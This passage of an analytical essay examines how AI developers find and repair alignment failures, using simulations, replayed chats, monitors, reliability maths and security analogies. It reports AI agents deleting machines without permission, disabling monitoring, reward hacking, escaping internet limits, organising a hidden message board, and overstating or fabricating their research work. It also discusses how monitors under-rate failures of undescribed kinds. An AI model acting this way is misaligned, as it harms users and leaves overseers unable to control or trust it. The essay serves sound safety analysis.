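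A judge saw one real and one simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one. Without help, the simulating model fooled the judge only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands with their results, and read-only access to network services. With these, it fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing. In the later trial for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol itself as the judge, the figure was 42%. It may have been lower because Sol, a stronger judge, spotted flaws that GPT-5.4 missed, but the sessions and the simulator had also changed.

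These simulations have given useful warnings. OpenAI forecast that Sol would take actions that users would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of staff use then found an increase of similar size. In September 2026, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

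All of these compare how often models do things that a monitor can already flag. The simulation is probably weakest where a new failure is most likely to turn up. The simulator can copy the recorded result if the new model issues the same command as the old one, but otherwise it has to predict the result, and it will tend to predict whatever usually happens. For example, a simulator that handles one session at a time would be unlikely to produce a note from another agent like the one that started OpenAI's internal message board.

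OpenAI also audited simulated ChatGPT replies from Sol for new classes of misbehaviour and found none. It published this result on 9 July 2026, just after agents on its own systems had set up their second message board. An audit of single replies to ChatGPT users could not have found a group of agents organising itself, so a clean result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

Companies that build products on these models have begun to run their own simulations. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer service agents before customers use them. The agent chooses its tools as it would in production, but any tool that could change an account returns an invented response. A batch of 100 sessions takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have caught failed tool calls and regressions in the agents' behaviour. By the 3/f rule, 100 sessions will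 reliably reveal only failures that occur in at least about 3% of sessions. Nubank does not expect the simulation to reproduce production, and still relies on live evaluation before deciding on a wider release.

Before public release, the remaining way to find failures that require real tools and long tasks is limited use by staff. OpenAI's monitor found several of Sol's failures during such use. In one, a user had given Sol permission to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, deleted the contents of three others without asking, and later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be lost. No customer was involved, but this happened in real use, on a colleague's machines. So for agents, the premise that unseen failures are found mainly in use still holds, provided that "use" includes use by the developer's own staff.

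### What outsiders can do

Only the developer has its users' conversations. Outside researchers can instead use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. OpenAI's researchers replayed about 100,000 of these with several of its models and compared the results with the real rates.

Forecasts from WildChat were more accurate than one might expect, given that its conversations are two or three years old. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, while forecasts from recent OpenAI data were off by 1.75. The WildChat forecasts also identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

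WildChat is a much worse guide to misbehaviour in work like an agent's. Sheahan and Carroll's errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour closest to such work, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, as for the rest. WildChat has very little material of this kind, since about two-thirds of the conversations they sampled contain no more than two user messages, and 3% are a single greeting. An outside auditor can therefore check everyday chat reasonably well, but has no comparable public record for the settings in which most of the 2026 incidents happened.

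### Searching for failures nobody has described

An auditor can also have an AI model invent situations instead of using past conversations. Petri, the tool Chen and colleagues used to score repaired models, works this way. Its scenarios can include a tool that no customer has used yet or a temptation that would arise once in a billion conversations, so neither of the limits on replays applies. But Petri doesn't show how often a failure would happen in real use, and an invented scene is more likely to look like a test. Its scenarios also target dangers that people have already named, such as deception and resistance to oversight.

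Sheahan and Carroll compared the two approaches. They replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked a judge to flag whatever it considered misaligned, without giving it a list of behaviors to look for. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of those models in the same order.

That is odd, because one method uses mostly short, mundane chats and the other uses elaborate scenarios about high-stakes misconduct. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may largely reflect common faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which is right. In either case, the two methods can agree about which models are worse without either having found a kind of failure that was new to its designers.

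Some automated searches look for a specific kind of failure. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models, rewarding it through repeated contests with them, and it is particularly good at finding prompt injections. The company also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours looking for jailbreaks that would work on GPT-5.6 across many requests. Searches like these can find attacks that no person would have thought of, but they find new ways to cause a known kind of failure. Most of the public incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues examined had no attacker.

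Calculator hacking is a documented case of an automated audit identifying a kind of failure that was not on its list, though only in retrospect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a more modest example. OpenAI's monitor had flagged somewhat more misbehaviour in simulated coding sessions with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5.4. OpenAI sorted the flagged sessions by what the user was doing and what the model did wrong, and people reviewed the groups. GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 to treat existing work as its own, to ignore limits on which code it could change, and to start making changes when the user had only asked a question. None of this was severe, and these are narrower categories of familiar misbehaviour more than new kinds, but a developer could write a useful test for each before any customer complained.

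OpenAI has also tested how well its monitor detects kinds of misbehaviour that have not been described to it. The monitor's instructions list kinds of misbehaviour, and it rates each session for severity from 0 to 4. For each example of real misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the relevant kind, or nearly all the detail about it, from the instructions and ran the monitor again. Of the cases that belonged at level 3, the monitor still rated 95% at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3.

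So the monitor usually flagged these cases but rated them too low. That would matter less if people read everything it flagged, but OpenAI's reviewers mainly read levels 3 and 4. More than half of the serious cases of an undescribed kind would have been rated below that, where people seldom look. OpenAI says it is building further stages that escalate lower-rated sessions when they look unusual, which seems the right remedy. The experiment may also overstate how well the monitor detects new kinds of failure, because people had already recognised each kind it removed, and a model trained on recent text may have learned about such failures there.

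Many of these audits depend on reading the model's reasoning as well as its answer. For example, a judge deciding whether a model fabricated a fact looks for signs that its reasoning treated the claim as false or unsupported. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

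Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat experiments without showing the judge the model's reasoning, which gives a rough idea of how much an audit loses without access to it. The average error on misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the judge needs to know how confident the model really was.

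## How much does faster repair speed up the whole cycle?

Chen and colleagues' agents repaired well-understood failures in a day or two, but OpenAI took weeks or months to recognise several of its failures in 2026. How much faster repair speeds up the whole cycle depends on how discovery and repair interact. The three simple models below are used to estimate the effect, and all their inputs are illustrative round numbers, not measurements.

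### One failure at a time

Suppose a developer handles one failure at a time, and takes 60 days to find it and 30 days to repair it. The whole cycle lasts 90 days. If automated researchers make repair ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks to 63 days, and the developer gets through failures 1.43 times as fast. Even instant repair would leave the 60 days of finding, so the gain can never exceed 1.5. If finding takes F days, repair takes R days and repair becomes k times as fast, then

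speed-up = (F + R) / (F + R/k)

Amdahl's law limits the gain from faster repair, because the time needed to find the problem stays the same. If finding a problem took 30 days and repairing it took 60, making repair ten times faster would cut the cycle from 90 days to 36, a 2.5-fold speedup. The time needed to find a problem varies widely in practice. OpenAI recognised the sycophancy in GPT-4o within days, but took two months to recognise its agents' message board.

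The calculation assumes that every repair holds. Suppose a failed repair sends the developer back to the start, because somebody has to notice the failure again. If 90% of slow repairs hold, a lasting repair takes 100 days on average. If only half of the fast ones hold, it takes 126 days, even though each repair is ten times faster. Fast repairs have to hold at least 63% of the time to match the slow ones. Going back to the start after every failed repair is a harsh assumption, since tests in unfamiliar situations would expose many bad repairs before release.

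### Finding and repairing in parallel

Large developers keep looking for failures while they repair earlier ones. Suppose one team finds 6 failures a month and another repairs 4. The backlog grows by 2 a month and reaches 60 after two and a half years. Automated researchers then raise the repair team's capacity to 40 a month.

| Per month | Before | While the backlog lasts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
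| Failures found | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Failures repaired | 4 | 40 | 6 |
| Change in the backlog | +2 | −34 | 0 |

For just under two months, the developer repairs failures ten times as fast as before, which clears the backlog. After that, it has only 6 new failures a month to repair, so its lasting repair rate is 1.5 times the original and most of the new capacity goes unused. In this model, the bottleneck moves to discovery, but only after the backlog is cleared.

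The model has no step between finding a failure and repairing it, and its repairs never break anything. Software security shows why both omissions matter, because AI sped up finding there first. In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several of these organisations were finding flaws more than ten times as fast, and that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

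Those were early figures, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but the extra time did not help much. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found that by November maintainers had fixed 25% of the flaws that a security firm checked before Anthropic reported them, and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly without that check. These figures cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't strictly comparable with the May count.

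Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix outside reports in 2026, but only 16 to 26 days for reports that named an AI system as the finder. An AI company repairing its own model is more like Mozilla than a volunteer maintainer, so the low figures for open-source software probably overstate how badly it would fall behind on repairs.

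The developer in the parallel model would still have to decide which reports deserve a repair. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that assessing a report takes hours to days, and longer when the report is better, while the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, likewise counts validation and triage as part of the bottleneck. If the developer can assess only 5 failures a month, it will repair only 5 a month in the long run, however many agents it has. For a language model, assessment includes deciding whether an odd session is a failure and what a test of it should measure.

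Hurried repairs can also do damage. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) cites reporting that a week of outages in November, at organisations including Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration, may have come from the rush to patch. Repairs to models could do damage too, since the models that Chen and colleagues' agents repaired became somewhat worse at following instructions. If one repair in ten creates a new failure, a developer making six repairs a month will have a new failure to discover about every seven weeks.

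### What if the backlog never clears?

Researchers have known about jailbreaks, prompt injection and reward hacking for years and have benchmarks for them, yet current models are still prone to all three. A critic could therefore argue that repair is still the bottleneck and that finding more failures would only add to the list of unsolved ones.

The parallel model makes this objection more precise, because its backlog of 60 failures could have arisen in two ways. The developer may have known how to repair every failure but had time for only 4 a month. The agents would then clear the backlog as described. Or the developer may have known how to repair only 4 of each month's failures, while the other 2 needed a method that nobody had. All 60 failures in the backlog would then lack a known repair, so faster agents would clear none of them, and the developer would still repair 4 a month.

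Much of the evidence from 2026 supports the critic's view. OpenAI already knew about calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking, when it released GPT-5.4, and the behaviour was about three times as common in that model as in GPT-5.2. OpenAI's large search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 suggests that the company did not consider jailbreaks a solved problem either. Current models also repeated publicly reported mistakes in Wang and colleagues' tests, although anybody could have built such tests from the reports.

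The last result may have more to do with effort than method, though. Leaving a shared database alone during a code freeze does not sound unsolvable, and Wang and colleagues did not try to train the mistakes away. Chen and colleagues' agents tried to train away the three long-known failures and closed most of the gap on each, but they worked only with small models and had several benchmarks to train against.

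Jailbreaks and prompt injection also come from attackers who look for a new method when a developer blocks an old one, so a repair that covers most attacks today may cover fewer next year. Because a developer can know about jailbreaks in general without having discovered the next one, the problem is hard to assign to either discovery or iteration.

The objection refutes the claim that repair is no longer a limit. Fast repair could still help, because some failures are probably in the backlog only for lack of time. To find out how much of the backlog this explains, a developer could run automated researchers on all of it for a month, then use held-out tests to check which failures remain.

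### How often will the remaining failures happen?

Counting repairs gives equal weight to a failure that happens daily and one that happens once a decade. Reliability engineers can also put an upper limit on a program's expected failure rate after a period of use. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002) describe this limit, which they first published in 1996, in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*. A *fault* is an underlying weakness that produces one kind of failure, and the limit holds even if nobody knows how often each fault causes one.

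The worst fault causes failures at an intermediate rate, because people notice and repair a fault early if it often causes failures, and a fault that very rarely causes them survives but does little harm. Suppose a system starts with N faults and has been in use for t days. Each fault causes failures at its own steady rate of λ a day, people notice each failure with probability p, and a repair takes d days.

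1. People notice failures from this fault at a rate of pλ a day.
2. The fault is still there on day t only if nobody had noticed it by day t − d. The chance of this is e^(−pλ(t − d)).
3. The expected number of failures it causes on day t is therefore λ × e^(−pλ(t − d)).
4. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that this is largest when λ = 1/(p(t − d)), where it equals 1/(e × p × (t − d)).
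5. No fault can contribute more than that on average, so for all N faults together:

failure rate ≤ N / (e × p × (t − d))

Here e is about 2.718, and t must be greater than d. Bishop and Bloomfield originally assumed that people notice every failure and correct the fault at once, which gives N/(e × t). They also give a version in which several failures happen before the correction, and using p is equivalent to setting the number of failures to 1/p. Their formula does not include the repair delay d, which enters only at step 2 because a fault that somebody noticed in the last d days is still in the system.

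With an illustrative 10 faults, the bound on the number of failures per 100 days is:

| Days in use | Chance of noticing each failure | 30-day repair | Instant repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 0.1 | 24.5 | 20.4 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 122.6 | 61.3 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 24.5 | 12.3 |

Removing a 30-day repair delay lowers the bound by only 17% after 180 days of use, but halves it after 60 days. Fast repair therefore matters more when a developer replaces its models often. The 60-day case is realistic, since the four ChatGPT releases that Williams and colleagues studied came a little over two months apart. However, a new model inherits some faults from the old one, and for those faults the days of use carry over.

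Raising the chance of noticing a failure from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the bound to a fifth in every case. Nobody knows how many faults, N, a language model has, or quite how to count them, but N cancels out of these comparisons.

On average, a fault causes 1/p failures up to and including the first one somebody notices, and another λd during the repair. If p is 0.1 and the repair takes 30 days, a fault that causes one failure a day will cause 10 + 30 = 40 in total. Cutting the repair to 3 days reduces this to 13. For a fault that causes one failure every 100 days, the same cut only reduces the total from 10.3 to 10.03. Faster repair therefore mainly limits the damage from common failures. If a failure is both rare and catastrophic, most of the protection has to come from noticing it the first time or preventing it.

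The bound is a worst case, calculated as if every fault had the most damaging rate possible. The true failure rate is usually lower, and a 17% fall in the bound doesn't necessarily mean a 17% fall in failures. Bishop and Bloomfield also assume that people keep using the system in the same way and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged. Retraining a model can easily break the second assumption. If retraining also taught the model to hide its failures, p would fall. If p halved, the bound after 180 days would be 67% higher with instant repair than with the 30-day delay and the original p.

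### Why each new failure costs more to find

Experience with *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds huge numbers of random inputs to other software until something breaks, suggests that the effort needed to notice more problems by searching harder grows quickly. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. To estimate the effect of adding machines, they counted two machines running for one hour as one machine running for two hours. This overstates the benefit of extra machines, because real machines lose time coordinating.

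More machines found the same flaws proportionally faster. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known flaw, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find as many flaws as one machine found in 5 hours 40 minutes. But when the running time was fixed, each doubling of the machines added roughly the same small number of flaws. In 8-minute runs, 32 times as many machines found only about four more. A straight line through these results, with the number of machines on a logarithmic scale, explained 97% of the variation. For some programs, code coverage, which measures how much of a program the inputs reach, grew even more slowly than this as machines were added.

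The reason is that some flaws are far easier to hit than others. If one failure occurs once in 2,000 sessions, a second once in 4,000, a third once in 8,000 and so on, a search of a million sessions will find roughly the first ten. Doubling the search to two million will find about one more, and finding twenty takes about a billion. If all the failures were equally common, a search a few times larger would find nearly all of them. Böhme and Falk say that their law does not hold when every flaw is equally likely or when only one is left. They recommend building smarter fuzzers instead of buying more machines.

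### Has AI-guided search changed the picture?

AI models search much more intelligently than fuzzers, and better models have found many more bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 22 security bugs after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and then 271 after a search with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) compares seven models on the core of the Windows operating system. GPT-5.6 Sol found 116 distinct bugs, and the others found between 4 and 56. Sol and an open-weight model, GLM, made about the same number of test runs, but Sol's runs caused 431 crashes and GLM's caused only 76. Across all the searches, the number of test runs was only weakly related to the number of bugs found (a rank correlation of 0.29).

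Running the same searcher for longer still brings diminishing returns. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten scans of one version of Pillow, an image-processing library, by the same AI system. A typical scan flagged about 134 places in the code. A second scan added 32 on average, and a third added 18. The last five scans together added about 35, almost the same as the second scan alone. This is very close to the pattern in fuzzing, although the scans counted suspected bugs, not confirmed ones.

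Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for spending in *PROBE*. They asked AI agents to find 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects went on to fix over 18 months. The small model GPT-5.6 Luna found 5.3% of them for $8 and 17.3% for $131 when set to reason more, a gain of about three percentage points for each doubling of the cost.

At its highest setting, Luna did slightly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at its medium setting, for about a fifth of the price. But Luna found only 4 bugs in the Windows test, while Sol found 116. Extra spending can apparently make up for a weaker model on ordinary bugs, but perhaps not on difficult ones.

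So AI seems to have made many more bugs practical to find, but each further bug still takes more effort than the last. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, is more hopeful. In The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, he calls the defects "finite" and says that defenders can "finally find them all". A fixed piece of code does have a finite number of defects, but the public records do not yet suggest that defenders are close to finding them all. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Severe bugs at least ten years old were turning up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, and showed no sign of running out in the code whose age the team could establish.

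A search may never find some flaws, however long it runs. The Pillow researchers also tried five AI scanning set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, which contained 64 flaws that its developers later disclosed. All five missed the same 21. One of these flaws let the software use the same number for several encrypted messages, though each number should be used only once. The researchers' own scanner looks for dangerous operations at particular places in the code, so it has no rule that can describe this mistake, and repeating the scan would not help.

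### Would this hold for the behaviour of AI models?

Böhme and Falk measured crashes and code coverage, so their law applies to alignment failures only if those also vary widely in how often they happen. Known failures do vary this way. In GPT-5.4, fabricated facts were about 20 times as common as help with violent wrongdoing, and both are common enough for OpenAI to track. Undiscovered failures are probably rarer still. If their rates are spread out in the same way, replaying twice as many conversations would reveal only a few more kinds of failure.

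The law also might not carry over, for two reasons. Several failures can share a cause, as blackmail and sabotage seemed to in Anthropic's experiments. One broad repair might then remove a group of rare failures before anyone has seen them, which rarely happens with bugs in separate parts of a program. On the other hand, the law assumes that a large enough search would eventually reach every failure, but replays of single chats would miss some failures however many were run.

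AI auditors may also share blind spots. Paina and colleagues found that most of the bugs their agents reported were real, including 84% of those that maintainers had not fixed. But different agents tended to find the same kinds of bugs, such as faulty arithmetic, and often missed the incomplete input handling that maintainers fixed. An AI auditor could similarly report many real cases of misbehaviour and still miss the failures that users run into.

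If the law does hold, the search time grows from the 60 days in the one-at-a-time model. Suppose it doubles with each new failure, from 60 days to 120 and then 240. Cutting repair from 30 days to 3 would then make the first cycle 1.43 times as fast, the second 1.22 times and the third 1.11 times. A new model would interrupt this growth by bringing new common failures, which are quick to find. A developer that replaces its models every two months may therefore keep benefiting from fast repair, but never use any one model long enough to find its rarest failures.

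## Does slow discovery hold safety research behind capabilities research?

Safety research can get faster and still fall behind, because capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more, is speeding up too. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI is accelerating capabilities research at Anthropic. It estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

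The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because the evidence might help competitors.

If a doubling is about right, safety research needs more than fast repair to keep up. For the developer that handles one failure at a time, making repair ten times as fast shortened the cycle only from 90 days to 63. To double its pace, the developer needs a 45-day cycle, so it must also cut the search from 60 days to 42.

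There are several reasons to doubt that developers can keep cutting search time by 30%. Capability researchers seem to get quicker feedback. They can also repeat a failed experiment, whereas some safety failures may be too severe or too well hidden to learn from. And each more capable model may fail in ways that the old tests miss.

### Whose experiments give quicker answers?

A capability researcher can usually tell whether an experiment worked, because a successful one raises benchmark scores and customers later pay for the better model. Harder alignment failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

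Long sessions alone would not put safety at a disadvantage, since anyone training agents to do week-long tasks also has to wait a week for results. Rarity probably matters more. To tell whether a new version of a model is better than the old one, a researcher needs roughly this many sessions of each:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two versions succeed or fail, and the constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A capability researcher needs about 380 sessions of each version to confirm that the success rate has risen from 50% to 60%. A safety researcher needs about 47,000 of each to confirm that a failure rate has halved from one session in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

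An incident-derived test removes most of this disadvantage by putting the model in a situation where the failure is common. If the old version fails in 20% of replays and the new one in 10%, about 200 sessions of each are enough to detect the difference. Feedback on a known failure can therefore be as quick as feedback on a capability, at least when each session is short. These tests don't speed up the discovery of new failures, because nobody yet knows which situation to recreate.

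Slower experiments also don't slow research proportionally. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim et al., 2026) describes AI agents that worked for twelve weeks to improve two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. An experiment took 6 to 52 minutes in one part and 9 to 19 hours in the other, where it cost about 760 times as much. The agents ran more than 150 of the fast experiments and more than 60 of the slow ones. They improved on the hand-tuned versions by a factor of 2.1 with the fast experiments and 1.82 with the slow ones. The comparison is loose because the two parts have different measures of success, but the slower research clearly still made progress.

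A single agent working alone had achieved only a 1.10 times improvement on the expensive experiments, so the team had to organise them differently. One agent corrected the code before it ran, and another suggested a new direction whenever progress stopped. Alignment researchers whose tests take days could use the same approach, though it would help them more with fixing known problems than with finding new ones.

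### How well do agents do open-ended research?

Capabilities research has open-ended parts too, and AI agents still do them badly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had not seen the SDPO paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access to beat a strong existing method.

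Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after accounting for its much slower training, or 35% on a more generous assessment. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training in the hope of a lucky score, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper during training and still did not match its results, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too.

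Quick feedback was not enough for the agents in this test, even though they had a clear score to improve. Chen and colleagues' agents did much better at repairing alignment failures, but their task was easier. They started from models that behaved badly and could build on published methods, while Epoch's agents had to find something new that beat a method already known to be good.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research tasks that have no score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model usage, GPU credits and full access to the web. The human researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions, giving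 one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents completed all the engineering without help, and their first ideas closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these ideas on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times, often for the same faults the human graders later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

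A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Agents have also done poorly outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine agents wrote follow-ups to scientific papers from US national laboratories. None of the 135 follow-ups met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

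Even in capabilities research, scores can be a poor guide to what customers want. Chandran and colleagues had not yet checked their offline gains against customer outcomes, and trials with customers were still under way. In one of the two systems, the agents found they could raise the score by sorting books into ever smaller groups, until many groups at the deeper levels held only one book. The agents never questioned whether the score reflected how useful the groups were for browsing, as it was meant to.

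These results weaken the claim that capabilities research is easy to automate, but they do not show that safety research will keep up. Anthropic's apparent doubling happened despite these weaknesses in agents, presumably because its researchers supply the ideas and leave much of the engineering to AI. Safety researchers can divide repair work the same way. They can hand over less of discovery, because much of it is judging whether something odd matters. An agent that responds to criticism by adding caveats may be badly suited to that judgment.

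### Can people check the work?

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares alignment and capabilities research by how people can evaluate them. Experiments can settle some questions, and formal proofs can settle others. He calls research *conceptual* when neither helps much, as in much of philosophy and in forecasts about systems nobody has built. He thinks capabilities research may well be easier to automate than alignment research, partly because alignment includes more conceptual work.

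Carlsmith is nevertheless cautiously optimistic about the rest. Much alignment research is experimental, and people have a reasonable record of evaluating experiments in biology or physics. Companies also have commercial reasons to make AI good at experimental science, so alignment researchers would benefit from methods that others pay to develop. He makes an exception for a scheming AI, which might do honest work in biology but sabotage work on alignment.

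Discovery doesn't fit this scheme well. If an AI auditor reports a new kind of failure, people can check whether it is real, but if the auditor reports nothing, they can't tell whether there was nothing to find. A developer can therefore reward an auditor for what it finds, but can measure what it misses only by planting failures or waiting for real ones to appear. But planted failures are ones that somebody has already imagined. Capability researchers also don't know which better methods they have overlooked, but their problem is milder because missing one only slows their progress.

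### Failures that allow no second attempt

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes the broader case in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth argues that if this works for AI, people will probably fix the problems they see, so if AI causes a catastrophe, it will most likely be for a reason that trial and error could not handle.

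Wentworth gives several such reasons. An AI system might become so powerful so quickly that people get no chance to correct the first serious mistake. It might behave well until it can misbehave safely. Training on human approval might reward it for hiding problems. People might fail to ask the right question. In one of his examples, somebody asks an AI to design a simple fusion power generator. The design works, but nobody asks whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb.

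A failed capability experiment is rarely like this. It wastes computing time, and the researchers can run it again with a different setting. Still, Wentworth's argument is about what a catastrophe would probably look like, so it can't be used to judge how likely one is. It is a good reason to work on failures that iteration cannot fix, even if most failures are ordinary.

Harmless versions of a severe failure could supply the lesson at a lower cost. Suppose a share s of a failure's occurrences are severe, and the developer notices each harmless one with probability r and repairs the fault at once. The chance that a severe case happens before the developer has noticed anything is

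s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

If one occurrence in 50 is severe and the developer notices a tenth of the harmless ones, this chance is about 17%. If it notices half of them, the chance falls to about 4%. So better monitoring can make a dangerous failure much more recoverable, even if the failure occurs just as often.

Anthropic found its three cases of unauthorised access by reviewing more than 141,000 records of hacking tests, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. The two affected companies had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them. Without the records, perhaps nobody would have learned from these cases.

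The same article says that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during a search task. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. It had previously taken OpenAI 68 days to connect its agents' first message to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was surely faster this time partly because it knew to look for agents reaching the internet, which was by then a familiar problem. But it still had not learned to prevent such escapes, even though its training already penalised them.

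Near misses would not help with every failure on Wentworth's list. If a model misbehaves only when the stakes are high enough, there are no harmless cases to notice, and s in the formula is close to 1. If the model can tell that its access is limited, a limited release won't reveal such a failure either.

### Does a better model find more failures than it adds?

Greater capability can create new failures. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want persistence from an agent that works for days, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for a way round a restriction. A test written for a model that gave up at the first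 obstacle might never have revealed this behaviour.

Earlier repairs may not last, either. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their agents' improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers teach many new capabilities. If later training undoes some repairs, the safety team has to repeat them for every model, while the capabilities team keeps most of what it has gained.

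But a more capable model can also be better at looking for failures, as OpenAI's stronger judges and the better bug-finding models were. Which effect is larger depends on how fast each one grows. If a new model has 10 new kinds of failure and the auditors miss half, it is released with 5 that nobody knows about. If the next model has 20, the auditors can miss no more than a quarter to keep that number at 5. Nobody has measured the number of new kinds of failure or the share auditors miss across several generations of models, so it is too early to say which effect is growing faster.

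Amazon's experiment offers one hopeful example. While testing an unrelated change, an agent noticed, without being asked to look at coverage, that the recommendation system covered only about 17% of the catalogue because the other books had no purchase history to learn from. It designed a fallback that used each book's text and extended coverage to the whole catalogue. Chandran and colleagues explain that if the team had not included coverage statistics in the agent's instructions, it would have gone on improving recommendations for the same 17%.

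So an agent can discover a problem that nobody has described if the problem shows up in the records it has. But before a release, a developer's strongest available auditor is usually either the previous model, which may not understand what its successor can do, or the new model itself, which may overlook its own faults or conceal them. A developer therefore has good reason to use both.

### Do discovered failures slow capabilities down?

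The two kinds of research are connected, because a serious safety failure can also stop capabilities work. OpenAI held back its models three times in the late summer and autumn of 2026.

| Announced | What OpenAI held back | Stated reason | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Some frontier training | Safety, after the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks |
| 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its latest models | A research model had gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October |
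| 28 September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short of OpenAI's safety standard | No date given |

Reports describe the scope of the August pause differently. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) said OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) said only some training had stopped, and Axios reported that the pause covered some reinforcement learning.

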